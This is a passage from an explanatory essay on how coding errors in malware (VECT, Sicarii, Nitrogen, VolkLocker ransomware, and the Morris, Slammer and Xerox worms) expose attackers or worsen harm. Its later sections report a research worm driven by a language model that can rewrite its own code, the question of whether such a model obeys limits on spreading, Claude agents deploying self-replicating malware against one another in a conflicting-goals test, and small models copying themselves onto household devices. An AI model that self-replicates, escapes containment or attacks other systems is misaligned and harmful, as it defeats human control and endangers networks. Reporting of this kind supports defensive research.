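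An obvious failure doesn't help if people misread it. According to a US indictment made public in 2022, the Triton malware caused two emergency shutdowns. Staff blamed the first, in June 2017, on an equipment fault, and the intruders kept their access until after the second, in August. McMahon could easily have made the same mistake by accepting Claude's first explanation of his crash.

On December 17, 2016, attackers used the Industroyer malware to cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption for roughly an hour. One component was meant to disable devices that protect grid equipment from damage, but analysts concluded that a coding mistake stopped it from working. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had wanted to cause physical damage, which would have taken much longer to repair than the blackout.

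If Slowik is right, the mistake may have prevented a long winter outage in Kyiv. But his argument depends on inferring the attackers' plan from their code, and the plan might have failed for other reasons. Residents still lost power, and that blackout had already exposed the attackers, so the error didn't give them away. Attackers who learn of such a failure may correct it before their next attempt.

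WannaCry is harder to classify because nobody knows whether the feature that stopped it was an error. This ransomware worm began spreading on May 12, 2017, and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins registered the address that same day to track the outbreak, so new copies got an answer and shut down.

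Hutchins thought WannaCry's developers meant the check to detect analysts' test systems, some of which answer every such request. On that view, the check was a badly designed defense that let one person stop the worm. Others think the developers wanted a switch for turning WannaCry off. If so, the code worked as intended and someone else happened to use it, so WannaCry is not an example of an error limiting harm.

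Registering the address prevented a great deal of further damage, whatever the check was for, but it did not help computers that WannaCry had already encrypted. The attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, and the UK's National Audit Office estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

### Why these cases can't show how often errors expose attackers

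In all four cases, the attack had already harmed someone before the error or the check limited it. This is partly because of which attacks get reported. Victims usually have nothing to report when an error stops an attack before it does anything, and nobody reports an attack that succeeds unnoticed. An error that crashes a computer or shuts down a plant is much more likely to be reported.

This selection effect can make revealing errors look more common than they are. If errors expose 5 out of every 100 attacks, and 10% of the other 95 come to light in some other way, about 15 attacks become known, and errors exposed about a third of them. If errors expose 20 out of every 100 attacks, and half of the other 80 come to light in some other way, 60 attacks become known, and errors again exposed a third of them. Someone who sees only the known attacks can't tell the two situations apart, even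 though errors expose attacks four times as often in the second.

The known cases may be incomplete, because VoidLink's AI authorship came to light only through its developer's carelessness. A more careful developer with equally good code could have hidden the AI's role, and perhaps the malware too. Counting such cases would lower the share of attacks that errors expose, but they are the hardest to find.

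The known cases also leave out many errors that protect people. Malware that stops before doing harm, like some of Arctic Wolf's samples, doesn't make the news and turns up only in a collection of files, if at all. Errors could therefore prevent many more attacks than the famous cases suggest, even if they expose a smaller share of attackers.

A better estimate would start from attacks that researchers found without the help of a crash. PyPI might be a good source, because it receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day and outside researchers regularly scan them for malware. They could record which malicious packages contain an error that users would notice, and compare how long packages with and without such an error stay available. This would still leave out malware that the scanners miss, as SafeDep's scanner at first missed LiteLLM 1.82.8, and it would cover only attacks through software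 packages. But it would include attackers whose code worked, and the cases here include hardly any.

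## Errors that turn extortion into permanent data loss

Ransomware is unusually sensitive to error because decryption has to work days or weeks after the attack, once the victim has paid.

### Why a lost key is final

Encryption scrambles data using a secret number called a key, and anyone who has the key can reverse the process. Modern ciphers allow so many possible keys that guessing the right one is hopeless for both the victim and the attacker. Many ciphers also need a nonce, a number that the program uses only once so that two pieces of data encrypted with the same key don't look alike. A nonce need not be secret, but even someone who has the key can't decrypt the data without it.

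Ransomware often uses a pair of matching keys. The public key can only encrypt, so the attacker can safely include it in the malware while keeping the private key, which decrypts. The attacker can sell recovery only if the keys survive and match. Otherwise, nobody can use the encrypted data.

Retrying can't fix these errors, though it can fix many other failed steps in a long attack. By the time anyone tries to decrypt a file, the malware has already overwritten or deleted the original. Until then the attack appears successful, because the files are unreadable and the ransom note is on the screen.

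### What VECT destroys and what it leaves alone

VECT is ransomware-as-a-service, meaning its developers supply the program and a negotiation site to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* traces VECT's first advertisement to a Russian-language crime forum on December 31, 2025. Version 2.0 followed in February 2026. On April 28, Check Point Research published an analysis of all three variants, for Windows, Linux and VMware ESXi, a system that runs many virtual computers on one physical server.

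VECT encrypts small files whole. In any file larger than 128 KB, it encrypts four blocks of at most 32 KB each, one at the start of each quarter of the file, and uses a new random nonce for each block. It saves only the last of the four nonces. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible nonces, so someone who had the right key and tried a trillion nonces a second would need about 2.5 billion years to try them all for one block.

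All three versions contain the same mistake. Check Point Research also found it in an older ESXi version that criminals had used before 2.0 came out. The mistake therefore dates back to the first known deployment, and nobody had corrected it by late April.

VECT makes at most three blocks of a large file, or 96 KB in total, unrecoverable and never encrypts the rest. For a file of *s* kilobytes, the lost share is at most 96/*s*.

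| Size of file | Share VECT encrypts | Share nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 129 KB | 99% | 74% |
| 256 KB | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 MB | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| 100 MB | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| 1 GB | 0.012% | 0.009% |

Published accounts often overstate the loss. Check Point Research writes at one point that the first three quarters of every large file are unrecoverable, but its own breakdown lists everything outside the four blocks as unchanged. The security company JUMPSEC, which tested the Windows version in April, put the loss at 75% for files above 128 KB, but that is the share lost within the encrypted blocks. Those blocks cover half of JUMPSEC's own 256 KB test file, so 37.5% of the file was lost.

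A small loss can still ruin a file. The first lost block is at the very beginning, where many formats store the information a program needs to open the file. A 300 KB spreadsheet with three missing blocks is probably unrecoverable. A virtual machine's disk may hold thousands of separate files, most of them nowhere near the damaged blocks, and a specialist could plausibly salvage many of them. Check Point Research calls VECT a wiper in practice. That description fits ordinary office documents better than the huge files companies most fear losing, though recovering data from a damaged virtual disk is slow and expensive and may fail.

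### Files that VECT fails to encrypt

JUMPSEC found a second mistake that helps the victim. When it ran the Windows version on test files of different sizes, the program fully encrypted an 18 KB file but only renamed a 64 KB file and added a few bytes of junk at the end, leaving its contents readable. According to JUMPSEC, this happens to every file between 32 and 128 KB. Check Point Research, by contrast, describes all files up to 128 KB as encrypted and fully recoverable with the attacker's key.

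*VECT: Ransomware That Can't Decrypt* (2026), by another security company, Morphisec, mostly supports JUMPSEC. Morphisec found the same fault in the Windows version but thinks its effect can vary, with some files only renamed and others left in an inconsistent state. It also found that the parts of the program that work on several files at once can interfere with one another. A file with VECT's extension may therefore be intact, fully encrypted, partly encrypted or damaged beyond what the attackers' own recovery tool can repair.

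The same routine destroys parts of large files and leaves many medium-sized ones undamaged. Compared with working ransomware, the first error amplifies harm and the second reduces it, and both can affect files in the same folder.

In VECT's ransom note, the attackers offer to decrypt up to four small files to prove that they can recover data. That test could succeed for files under 32 KB, but it would not show whether they can recover the databases and backups, which are the reason a company would consider paying.

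### Poor workmanship and an open door

Check Point Research found many other faults. Affiliates can choose between encryption speeds on Linux and ESXi, but the choice has no effect. The Windows version contains three checks for analysts' tools but never runs them. On Linux, a step meant to hide text inside the program scrambles it twice, which restores it. On a typical Windows machine with eight processors, the program starts 48 simultaneous tasks that compete for the same disk, which slows encryption. JUMPSEC's copy took several minutes to get through 18,000 files, compared with a benchmark of around 25,000 a minute for the established ransomware LockBit.

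Most of these faults help defenders. Slow encryption gives staff more time to shut systems down, and researchers can study the Windows version without having to get past its defenses. But one fault hurts victims. The link to the negotiation page in the ransom note JUMPSEC examined was dead, which left only one backup contact that affiliates could not change. Victims whose files were recoverable might still have had trouble reaching anyone who could recover them.

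Ransomware groups traditionally admit affiliates on reputation or for a fee. VECT instead announced that every member of BreachForums, a large criminal forum, would get access, and in April it sent out the keys by private message. Sophos puts the membership at more than 300,000 but expects far fewer to launch an attack. VECT's partner TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM compromise, stole more than 500,000 login credentials in its attack on the Trivy scanner alone, according to *Warning Over “Industrialized” Cyber-Attacks by Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026). People with no experience could therefore get ransomware that didn't work, and there was a large supply of stolen logins to use it with.

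The documented harm is much smaller than that suggests. Check Point Research found two victims, both from TeamPCP's campaign, on the leak site where VECT names companies it is extorting. Cyber Daily's *Vect unveiled* (2026), published a day after Check Point Research's analysis, reports that the group had claimed 25. VECT boasted on X of attacking 154 organizations and receiving "tens of successful payments". None of these numbers measures how many companies lost data through the flaw, since criminals can list a victim after stealing its files without encrypting anything.

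TeamPCP said it had only ever used its own encryption program, never VECT's, but Sophos reports at least one confirmed VECT deployment that used logins TeamPCP had stolen. VECT denied that the flaw existed, but it is well established because several research teams found it independently. The public evidence doesn't show how many companies the flaw has hurt.

### Whether a model made VECT's mistake

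The main evidence for AI authorship is an oddity elsewhere in the code. The Linux and ESXi versions shut down without encrypting anything if the computer seems to be in one of several former Soviet countries, including Ukraine. Russian-speaking criminals commonly spared Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, but most ransomware groups then dropped it from their lists. Check Point Research attributed its inclusion here to either AI or old code. A model could have learned from older text that Ukraine belonged with the other countries, or the developers could have reused code that already included it.

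In its less technical summary of the findings, Check Point says the exclusion points to code inherited from an older source, possibly leaked ransomware from before 2022, though AI assistance "cannot be ruled out". It also thinks the developers are probably newcomers, since basic testing would have caught many of the faults. If VECT did reuse leaked code, its claim to have written everything from scratch is false.

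Both theories are about the list of countries, and neither explains the lost nonces. A model, an inexperienced programmer or the author of the older code could have made that mistake. VECT is good evidence of how a mistake in ransomware can harm victims, but only weak evidence about AI-written code.

### Is the broken version worse than a working one?

JUMPSEC argues that VECT's incompetence makes it more dangerous, because victims can't buy their data back. Check Point warns that a corrected version would be "significantly more dangerous". The two companies agree about the facts, but JUMPSEC is considering the harm to a company VECT has already hit, while Check Point is considering the damage thousands of affiliates could do with a working version.

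For a single victim, the lost nonces matter only if the company would otherwise have recovered its data from the attackers. A company with good backups can restore its data either way. A company that has no backups and refuses to pay loses its data either way, although if the ransomware works, police might later seize the keys or the group might release them.

Suppose affiliates attack 100 companies, 60 of which have backups. If the ransomware works, half of the other 40 pay and get their data back, and 20 lose it permanently. If an error makes the data unrecoverable, all 40 lose it, twice as many. Some of them may also pay before they learn that paying won't restore their data.

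But if the working version attracted more affiliates and they attacked 400 companies, 160 would have no backups and 80 would lose their data for good, twice as many as with the broken version. In general, if a fraction *p* of the companies without backups would have paid and recovered their data, the working version causes more permanent loss once it leads to more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as many attacks. Here *p* is one half, so the threshold is twice as many attacks.

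Counting only permanent data loss also leaves out other harm that grows with every attack. Attackers steal data before encrypting it, and a lost nonce doesn't stop them from publishing it. Systems go down whether or not anyone can restore them later. Counting this harm would lower the threshold, so Check Point's warning is right if the flaw keeps many affiliates away. Nobody has published an estimate of how many it keeps away.

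### The same failure in Sicarii and Nitrogen

Sicarii, which also appeared in December 2025, loses a more important value than VECT does, the private key. According to Computer Weekly's account of Halcyon's findings, the program creates a new key pair on the victim's machine each time it runs, encrypts with it and discards the private key, so the attackers never have it. Cynthia Kaiser, who heads Halcyon's ransomware research, said victims who pay "won't get anything useful back."

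The loss is also more complete for each file. Sicarii encrypts whole files and deletes the originals, according to Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026), so no untouched parts remain to salvage. But it encrypts only common user folders, such as documents and pictures, while VECT on Windows goes through every drive it can reach.

Some of Sicarii's destruction is deliberate. The program also installs a script that corrupts the files a computer needs to start and tries to wipe the computer's disks, so working keys would not have made every Sicarii attack reversible.

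Halcyon has moderate confidence that the developers may have used AI tools. The group's spokesman gave this a little support when he told Check Point Research that AI had helped build the leak site, though a website is a much more ordinary request to a chatbot than encryption code. The operator also seemed inexperienced, for example openly asking for ransomware in public chat groups, and inexperience could explain the error equally well.

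In its January analysis, Check Point Research credited Sicarii with "credible ransomware functionality" but did not mention the discarded key, which Halcyon reported later. If professional analysts can examine ransomware closely without mentioning such a mistake, an inexperienced criminal can easily miss it.

By mid-January Sicarii had named one victim, a Greek manufacturer, and its operator called that attack "just a test". He also claimed that there were three to six earlier victims and that all of them had paid, but Check Point Research could not confirm this. If the claim was true and the program already had the flaw, those victims could not have recovered their data by paying.

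The same failure can occur in malware that shows no sign of AI use. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* describes a coding mistake in the Nitrogen group's ESXi malware that damages the public key before the program uses it. The program then encrypts every file with a public key that has no matching private key, so the attackers could not decrypt even one file as a demonstration.

Coveware, which helps companies respond to ransomware, says that Nitrogen derives from leaked code for building the Conti ransomware. That code became public in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Coveware doesn't say whether the mistake was in the leaked code or was introduced when Nitrogen's developers adapted it, so a model could in principle have been involved, but there is no evidence that one was. An ESXi server runs many virtual computers, so one faulty program can disable a large part of a company's systems.

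Four recent attacks or ransomware programs, JADEPUFFER, VECT, Sicarii and Nitrogen, have made at least some data impossible to recover. AI was clearly involved only in JADEPUFFER, where an AI agent left the victim without a usable key. AI involvement in the encryption code of VECT and Sicarii is a guess, and for Nitrogen there isn't even a guess. Four cases with such mixed origins can't show that AI-written ransomware loses keys more often than other ransomware.

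Experienced criminals have also damaged data by mistake. Ryuk was one of the most profitable ransomware groups in the years before language models could write useful code, but its recovery tool had a bug. Trend Micro's *Bug in Ryuk Ransomware’s Decryptor Can Lead to Loss of Data* explains that Ryuk encrypted only parts of files larger than about 54 MB, and that when the tool restored these files, a miscalculation could cut off the last byte, which matters in some file formats.

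Ryuk's victims were better off than Nitrogen's because the key still existed. In *Caution! Ryuk Ransomware decryptor damages larger files, even if you pay*, the security company Emsisoft offered a replacement tool that restored the files correctly, although victims still had to buy the key from the criminals. Emsisoft advised victims to copy their encrypted data before running any recovery tool so that they could try again if it failed, but a copy does not help if the attacker has already lost the key.

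### Mistakes that give the victim the key

An extortionist has to retain the decryption key and hide it from the victim. VECT, Sicarii and Nitrogen fail to retain it, while VolkLocker, from the pro-Russian hacktivist group CyberVolk, failed to hide it.

SentinelOne's *CyberVolk Returns* is the original analysis of VolkLocker, which CyberVolk launched in August 2025 and sold for $800 to $1,100 for one operating system. The program uses a single master key for all the files on a victim's machine and writes that key, unencrypted, to a hidden file there that it never deletes. A victim who finds the file can recover the data without paying. The Hacker News (2025) described the flaw the same way in December 2025.

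SentinelOne, a security company, thinks the hidden file is left over from testing, and that CyberVolk may not have known it was still in the versions its affiliates were using. It blames poor quality control in a group that was recruiting less skilled affiliates as fast as it could. Check Point's view of VECT is very similar. Both groups made mistakes with the same values, but CyberVolk's mistake saved victims the ransom, while VECT's made paying it useless.

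VolkLocker's victims have limited time to recover their files. When its timer runs out, after 48 hours by default, the program deletes the user's documents, desktop, downloads and pictures folders. By default, it also deletes them after three wrong key entries. A victim who doesn't know about the hidden file, or who tries keys carelessly, can still lose everything in those folders. SentinelOne showed that recovery is possible but doesn't report how many victims managed it.

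Attackers can also make a key too easy to guess. The Prometheus ransomware derived its keys from a fixed value and from how long the victim's computer had been running. IBM's *From thanos to prometheus* describes how the company's researchers used this weakness to write a recovery tool that helped one of the ransomware's victims.

Because of this weakness, a researcher testing a million possibilities a second would need at most about 43 minutes to try them all. That rough estimate assumes that the computer had been running for up to a month, or about 2.6 billion milliseconds, and that the program measured its running time in milliseconds. Finding one of VECT's lost nonces would take 2.5 billion years, even at a million times that speed. Nobody can reconstruct those nonces because, unlike Prometheus's numbers, they were properly random.

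Halcyon (2026) reports a weak random number generator in a more recent program, Crytox. Halcyon says its investigation helped Crytox victims recover critical data, but credits the recovery to working out how much the attackers had actually encrypted. Crytox is therefore a less certain example than Prometheus of an error that saved a victim's data.

### Which kind of mistake is more common

Nobody seems to have counted how often attackers' mistakes destroy keys and how often they expose them. Few cases are known, and researchers have good reasons to publicize one kind more than the other.

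Security companies announce when ransomware makes recovery impossible, because they want every victim to know before paying. Announcing a flaw that lets victims recover their data also tells the criminals what to fix. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, says the usual practice is to keep such flaws quiet while the attackers are active and to inform police and ransomware negotiators, who can then help victims privately. SentinelOne departed from this practice by publishing the VolkLocker flaw while CyberVolk was still operating.

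The public record therefore probably undercounts the mistakes that help victims, perhaps by a lot. Companies that negotiate with ransomware groups and restore victims' systems would know more because they see both kinds of failure, but they have the same reason to keep quiet.

Free recovery tools are the best public sign that mistakes that help victims are common. The No More Ransom project, which Europol, the Dutch police and security companies set up in 2016, has offered more than 100 of these tools, which suggests that criminals have often failed to protect their keys. But we can't calculate a rate from this number, because some of the tools use keys that police seized or that criminals released when they retired, and there is no matching list of ransomware that destroys data by accident. Many of the tools also deal with old ransomware that few people encounter now.

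Older successes may also be a poor guide because guessable keys like those of Prometheus could become rarer. In VECT, Sicarii, Nitrogen and VolkLocker, the ciphers were strong but the developers mishandled the keys. VECT used a respected free encryption library, which gave it excellent random numbers. Good libraries are easy to get, and a language model is likely to suggest one. If guessable keys do become rarer, researchers will have fewer ways to build recovery tools, but developers will still be able to lose a key or leave it exposed.

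This would make permanent loss more likely, but it is a guess from a handful of cases. VolkLocker also used strong, standard encryption, but its victims could still find the key on their own computers. Researchers could test the guess by having several models repeatedly write only the key-handling part of an ordinary backup program, then counting how often the data becomes unrecoverable and how often the key is left exposed. The experiment would need no malware and would separate the models' mistakes from those of the criminals who use them.

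## Worms that spread faster than their authors intended

VECT's lost nonces damage files only on machines where a criminal has run the program. A worm with the same mistake would copy it to every machine it infects, so a fault that would take up one owner's afternoon can do the same to thousands of owners on the same day. The author also can't recall the worm after releasing it. PyPI ended the LiteLLM downloads by removing the package from a single website, but a worm that spreads directly between machines has no central point from which to remove it.

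A bug in how a worm copies itself can also keep it from spreading beyond the first machine it infects, but in the famous outbreaks the copying worked and something else went wrong.

### The Xerox experiments

Around the end of the 1970s, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center wrote programs that found idle computers on the company's network and used them together on one job. They were the first to call self-spreading programs worms, and they lost control of one. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) notes that these worms were designed for useful work and didn't break into anything.

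In their 1982 paper *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp describe leaving a small worm running overnight on a few machines as a test. By morning, dozens of computers had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm took it over and it crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted while moving between machines and crashed any computer that tried to run it. The rest of the worm still worked and was designed to replace any computer it lost, so after each crash it searched for another machine.

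Some of the computers were in locked rooms, so nobody could switch them off by hand. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, and a message sent over the network halted every copy of the worm. About 100 crashed machines were left around the building.

Here each crash led to another, whereas an ordinary program usually stops doing harm when it crashes. The emergency stop worked because the researchers had planned for trouble on a network their employer owned. Someone who releases a worm onto other people's computers has a reason to leave out such a stop, because defenders could use it too, as Hutchins did with WannaCry's web address.

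### The Morris worm's one-in-seven rule

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the evening of November 2, 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers. According to the 1991 appeal judgment in *United States v. Morris*, he wanted to show how weak network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention and to use little of each computer's time. It did not delete its victims' files.

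Several copies of the worm on one computer would slow the computer down and make the worm easier to notice, so the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris worried that defenders would keep the worm out by programming their machines to answer "yes" every time. The court found that he therefore had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

If copies of the worm visit an infected machine 70 times, this rule leaves about 10 extra copies running there. Morris expected few to build up, because restarting a computer removed the worm and most owners restarted theirs every week or two. With one visit a day and a weekly restart, a machine would have had about one extra copy.

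The visits came much faster than that. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell machines between midnight and 7:30 the next morning, about one every two minutes. If all of them had been repeat visits to an infected machine, they would have left about 32 extra copies on it.

Part of the explanation is probably that visits increased as the worm made more copies of itself. According to Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who analyzed the program that month, each copy kept its own list of the machines it had infected and could leave them alone for up to 12 hours. But because the lists were separate, 50 copies elsewhere that knew a computer's address might all visit it. Each new copy could add visits to the machines around it, so a rule that did almost no harm on the first evening did more harm as the hours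 passed.

Spafford describes the rule a little differently from the court. In his account, one in seven copies, chosen at random, became "immortal" and never checked for others. On average, this would also leave about 10 extra copies after 70 visits. The chance that it would leave none is (6/7)⁷⁰, or roughly 1 in 50,000.

The check, which was supposed to prevent overload, also had faults. When two copies on a machine found each other, one was supposed to quit, but it first spent a long time guessing passwords. Heavy load could also make the check fail, leaving both copies running indefinitely.

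At night, a machine connecting a university to the internet would normally have fewer than 10 processes waiting to run. At the University of Utah, the number waiting reached 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer crashed when its number reached 68. Spafford reported in *The Internet Worm* (1989) that some machines failed completely because they ran out of memory or room for new processes.

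Morris chose the one-in-seven rule deliberately and the program implemented it correctly, but he had badly underestimated how often the worm would revisit a machine. A trial on one or two computers would have produced hardly any repeat visits, so the worm would have appeared to work as intended. Most laboratory tests of AI-written attack code also check whether a program works on only a few machines. A model could therefore write a worm that passes such a test but overloads a large network.

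### How the overload exposed the worm and delayed the response

The overload revealed the worm quickly. The worm reached the University of California, Berkeley, at 10:04 p.m., about five hours after its release, and staff there soon noticed an unusual load. By 5 a.m. a Berkeley team had found temporary steps to stop its spread. A worm that used as little computing time as Morris intended might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

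But the overload also delayed news of the remedy. Within hours, Morris realized that the worm was out of control and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning with brief instructions at 3:34 a.m. The network and its machines were so overloaded that the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. Noticing the error early made no difference, because Morris could not correct the copies already running.

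Spafford, who was defending against the worm, had the same trouble. At 7:30 a.m. his machines were so overloaded that he could not read his mail, which included a warning and a partial fix from Berkeley. He blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. A warning he forwarded at 8:18 a.m. did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Some institutions disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the instructions for removing the worm.

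The worm Morris released did far more harm than the quiet one he intended, mostly because it overloaded machines. Its early discovery offsets some of that harm, since a quiet worm would still have run on thousands of machines without permission, and someone would eventually have had to remove it from each of them.

Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage, but the court held that intending to get into the computers without authorization was enough. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine therefore stood, even though he had not meant to crash anything.

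### How many machines, and at what cost

Most accounts say that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers. That figure could be right, but it is the product of two guesses. The programmer Paul Graham, who knew Morris and was there when people came up with the number, wrote in his 2005 essay *The Submarine* that someone guessed the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking a hacker, surveyed the network and counted about 2,000 infected machines within 15 hours. Spafford says only that the worm spread to "thousands".

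Infection counts also leave out people who were affected even though the worm never reached their machines. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 computers at midday on November 3 and found the worm on between a third and a half of them, so at least 60 clean machines were out of use too. The US military cut its network's mail links to the main research network for almost a full day.

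The usual estimate of the total cost, generally credited to the US General Accounting Office, is $100,000 to $10 million. The lower figure is almost certainly too low. According to the appeal judgment, dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation, so two installations at the top of that range would together have spent more than $100,000. The higher figure works out to about $1,700 for each of 6,000 machines, which is believable if it includes the working time that ordinary users lost, but high if it covers only the staff who removed the worm.

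None of these estimates separates the cost of the overload from the cost of the break-ins. Even if the worm had not overloaded any machines, administrators would have had to remove it and fix the flaws it had used. The one-in-seven rule raised the total cost by an unknown amount.

### SQL Slammer and the epidemic curve

Researchers have much better measurements of SQL Slammer, a worm that appeared on January 25, 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines and that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Infections by Code Red, a worm from 2001, had taken about 37 minutes to double.

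Worm researchers describe this kind of growth with a simple curve that epidemiologists also use. If *N* machines are vulnerable and *I* of them are infected, the number of new infections per second is

β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*)

where β is the number of machines that one copy infects per second at the start. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected. At first this share is close to 1, and infections double every 0.693/β seconds. Later most of the machines that a copy finds already have the worm, so growth slows and then stops.

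Slammer's doubling time gives a β of about 0.08, meaning that each copy infected a new machine about every 12 seconds. Starting from a single infected machine and with 75,000 vulnerable ones, the curve gives these numbers:

| Time since release | Infected machines according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 |
| 1 minute | 130 |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | 1,500 |
| 2 minutes | 14,000 |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 55,000 |
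| 3 minutes | 73,000 |

Almost nobody would have noticed the worm in its first minute, and two minutes later it would have infected nearly every machine it could. Neither an administrator nor an author who saw a mistake after one minute could have responded soon enough.

The real worm followed the curve closely at first, then fell behind because its own traffic was filling the network. It still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Early on, each copy sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second. At the peak, all the copies together sent more than 55 million a second, or only about 730 each if all 75,000 machines were infected by then.

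Slammer had no destructive payload. It only copied itself, and restarting a machine removed it. Moore and colleagues still connected it with cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections. Its probes were about 400 bytes each, and at their peak they produced close to 180 gigabits of traffic a second, a huge amount for the internet of 2003. Many of the people it harmed did not own an infected machine but needed a network connection that Slammer had filled.

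The worm did all this despite a serious error in the random number generator it used to choose addresses to attack. The error confined each copy to a limited set of addresses, so a single copy could not have reached anyone outside its set. But Slammer's copies started from different points, and together they covered nearly the whole internet. If each copy could reach only a tenth of all addresses, for example, the chance that 100 independent copies would all miss a particular address would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

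An error that affects each copy of a worm differently tends to matter less as the worm spreads, because other copies make up for it. Morris's rule, which was the same in every copy, mattered more as his worm spread. Counting the errors in a worm's code would not show this difference.

Nobody has identified Slammer's author, so we don't know whether they intended the congestion. The lack of a payload suggests an experiment or a stunt, but an attacker who wanted to disrupt the internet would not have needed one. Slammer is good evidence that an error in a worm doesn't always limit the harm, but weaker evidence that a worm did more than its author wanted.

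### What the 2026 prototype did

People decided how all of these worms would behave before releasing them. In the research prototype that Scientific American covered in June 2026, a language model instead chooses what to do on each machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that they released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, for seven days each time. On average, it took full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network.

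The researchers blocked traffic to the outside world using controls that the worm could not reach from the machines it attacked. Another safeguard prevented the worm from running by accident anywhere else. They did not give the worm ways to hide, and they left important details out of the published paper.

Only 44% of the attempts to take over a machine worked. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the success rate for a full attack at about 37%, which he considered high enough to be concerning but low enough to make the experiment a useful test for future models that anyone can download.

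The worm spread anyway because other copies tried again. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance, five attempts per machine would succeed against 90% of machines. After a week of attempts, the worm had reached only 62%, so some machines must have been much harder to infect than others. The success rate per attempt is also somewhat misleading, because easy machines drop out after one or two attempts while difficult ones add many failures to the count.

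This resembles Slammer's random number generator. The model makes a different mistake each time, so one copy's faulty code does not stop the next copy. The high failure rate of AI-written code in single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how far such a worm would spread. The underlying model came out in 2025 and runs on a single graphics processor, and newer models write better code.

### Whether a model would respect the limits

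It is harder to say what happens to the errors that amplify harm. An author might want a model-driven worm to stay inside one company, or to skip machines that already have a copy. If ordinary code enforces the limit, that code can fail in the ways Morris's check did. If the limit is an instruction to the model, some copies may follow it and others may not.

Copies of a worm that ignore a limit on spreading multiply more than copies that obey it. In Spafford's account, one in seven copies of the Morris worm ignored other copies, and the rest were supposed to quit when they met one. After 70 visits to a machine, 10 extra copies would remain, all of which had never checked for others. A limit that a model follows 99% of the time could fail in the same way. The prototype's results do not show whether this would happen, because it was free to attack every machine on its network.

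The precautions in the experiment suggest that the concern is reasonable. The prototype could change its own source code after taking over a machine, so Guan and colleagues inspected the machines directly instead of relying on the worm's records of where it had spread. They also placed the main containment outside the worm's reach, which protected the public whatever the model did. A criminal who releases such a worm on the internet has no outer barrier, so any limits would have to be inside a program that can rewrite itself.

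It would also be harder to stop than Slammer, which administrators could block by installing one update that Microsoft had released six months before the outbreak. Nicolas Papernot, who led the prototype's development, said in an interview published by eNCA, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), that defenders now have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, including reused passwords and badly configured databases. He also said that a person still has to launch the worm.

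A worm may not always come from a person who wants one. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to convert one shared program into different programming languages. The agents ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. Their assignment was ordinary programming work with incompatible goals, so no person had chosen how far the malware should spread. Because the test set up the conflict deliberately, it doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use.

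### Anthropic's warning and the sceptics

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic warned that a worm might soon not need powerful computers. Small models could be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). One small model already ran on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tested.

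A model must do more than run on a device to spread to it. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the simplification included removing some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

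For now, then, errors are limiting this kind of worm. It would also spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, while Slammer's doubled every 8.5 seconds. Defenders would have time to respond but no central point to shut off. They might also take longer to notice the worm. Berkeley caught the Morris worm because staff were watching the load on an important machine, and hardly anyone watches the load on a television box.

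Some of the press coverage qualified the warning. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, judged the threat "less novel than it seems". Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), reported that the experiment had run into significant challenges but still raised concerns about new kinds of worm. Ars Technica also mentioned Mirai, a worm that had spread through household devices a decade earlier without AI. Mirai shows that these devices are easy targets, which supports Bonifacic's point about novelty but doesn't make the danger smaller.

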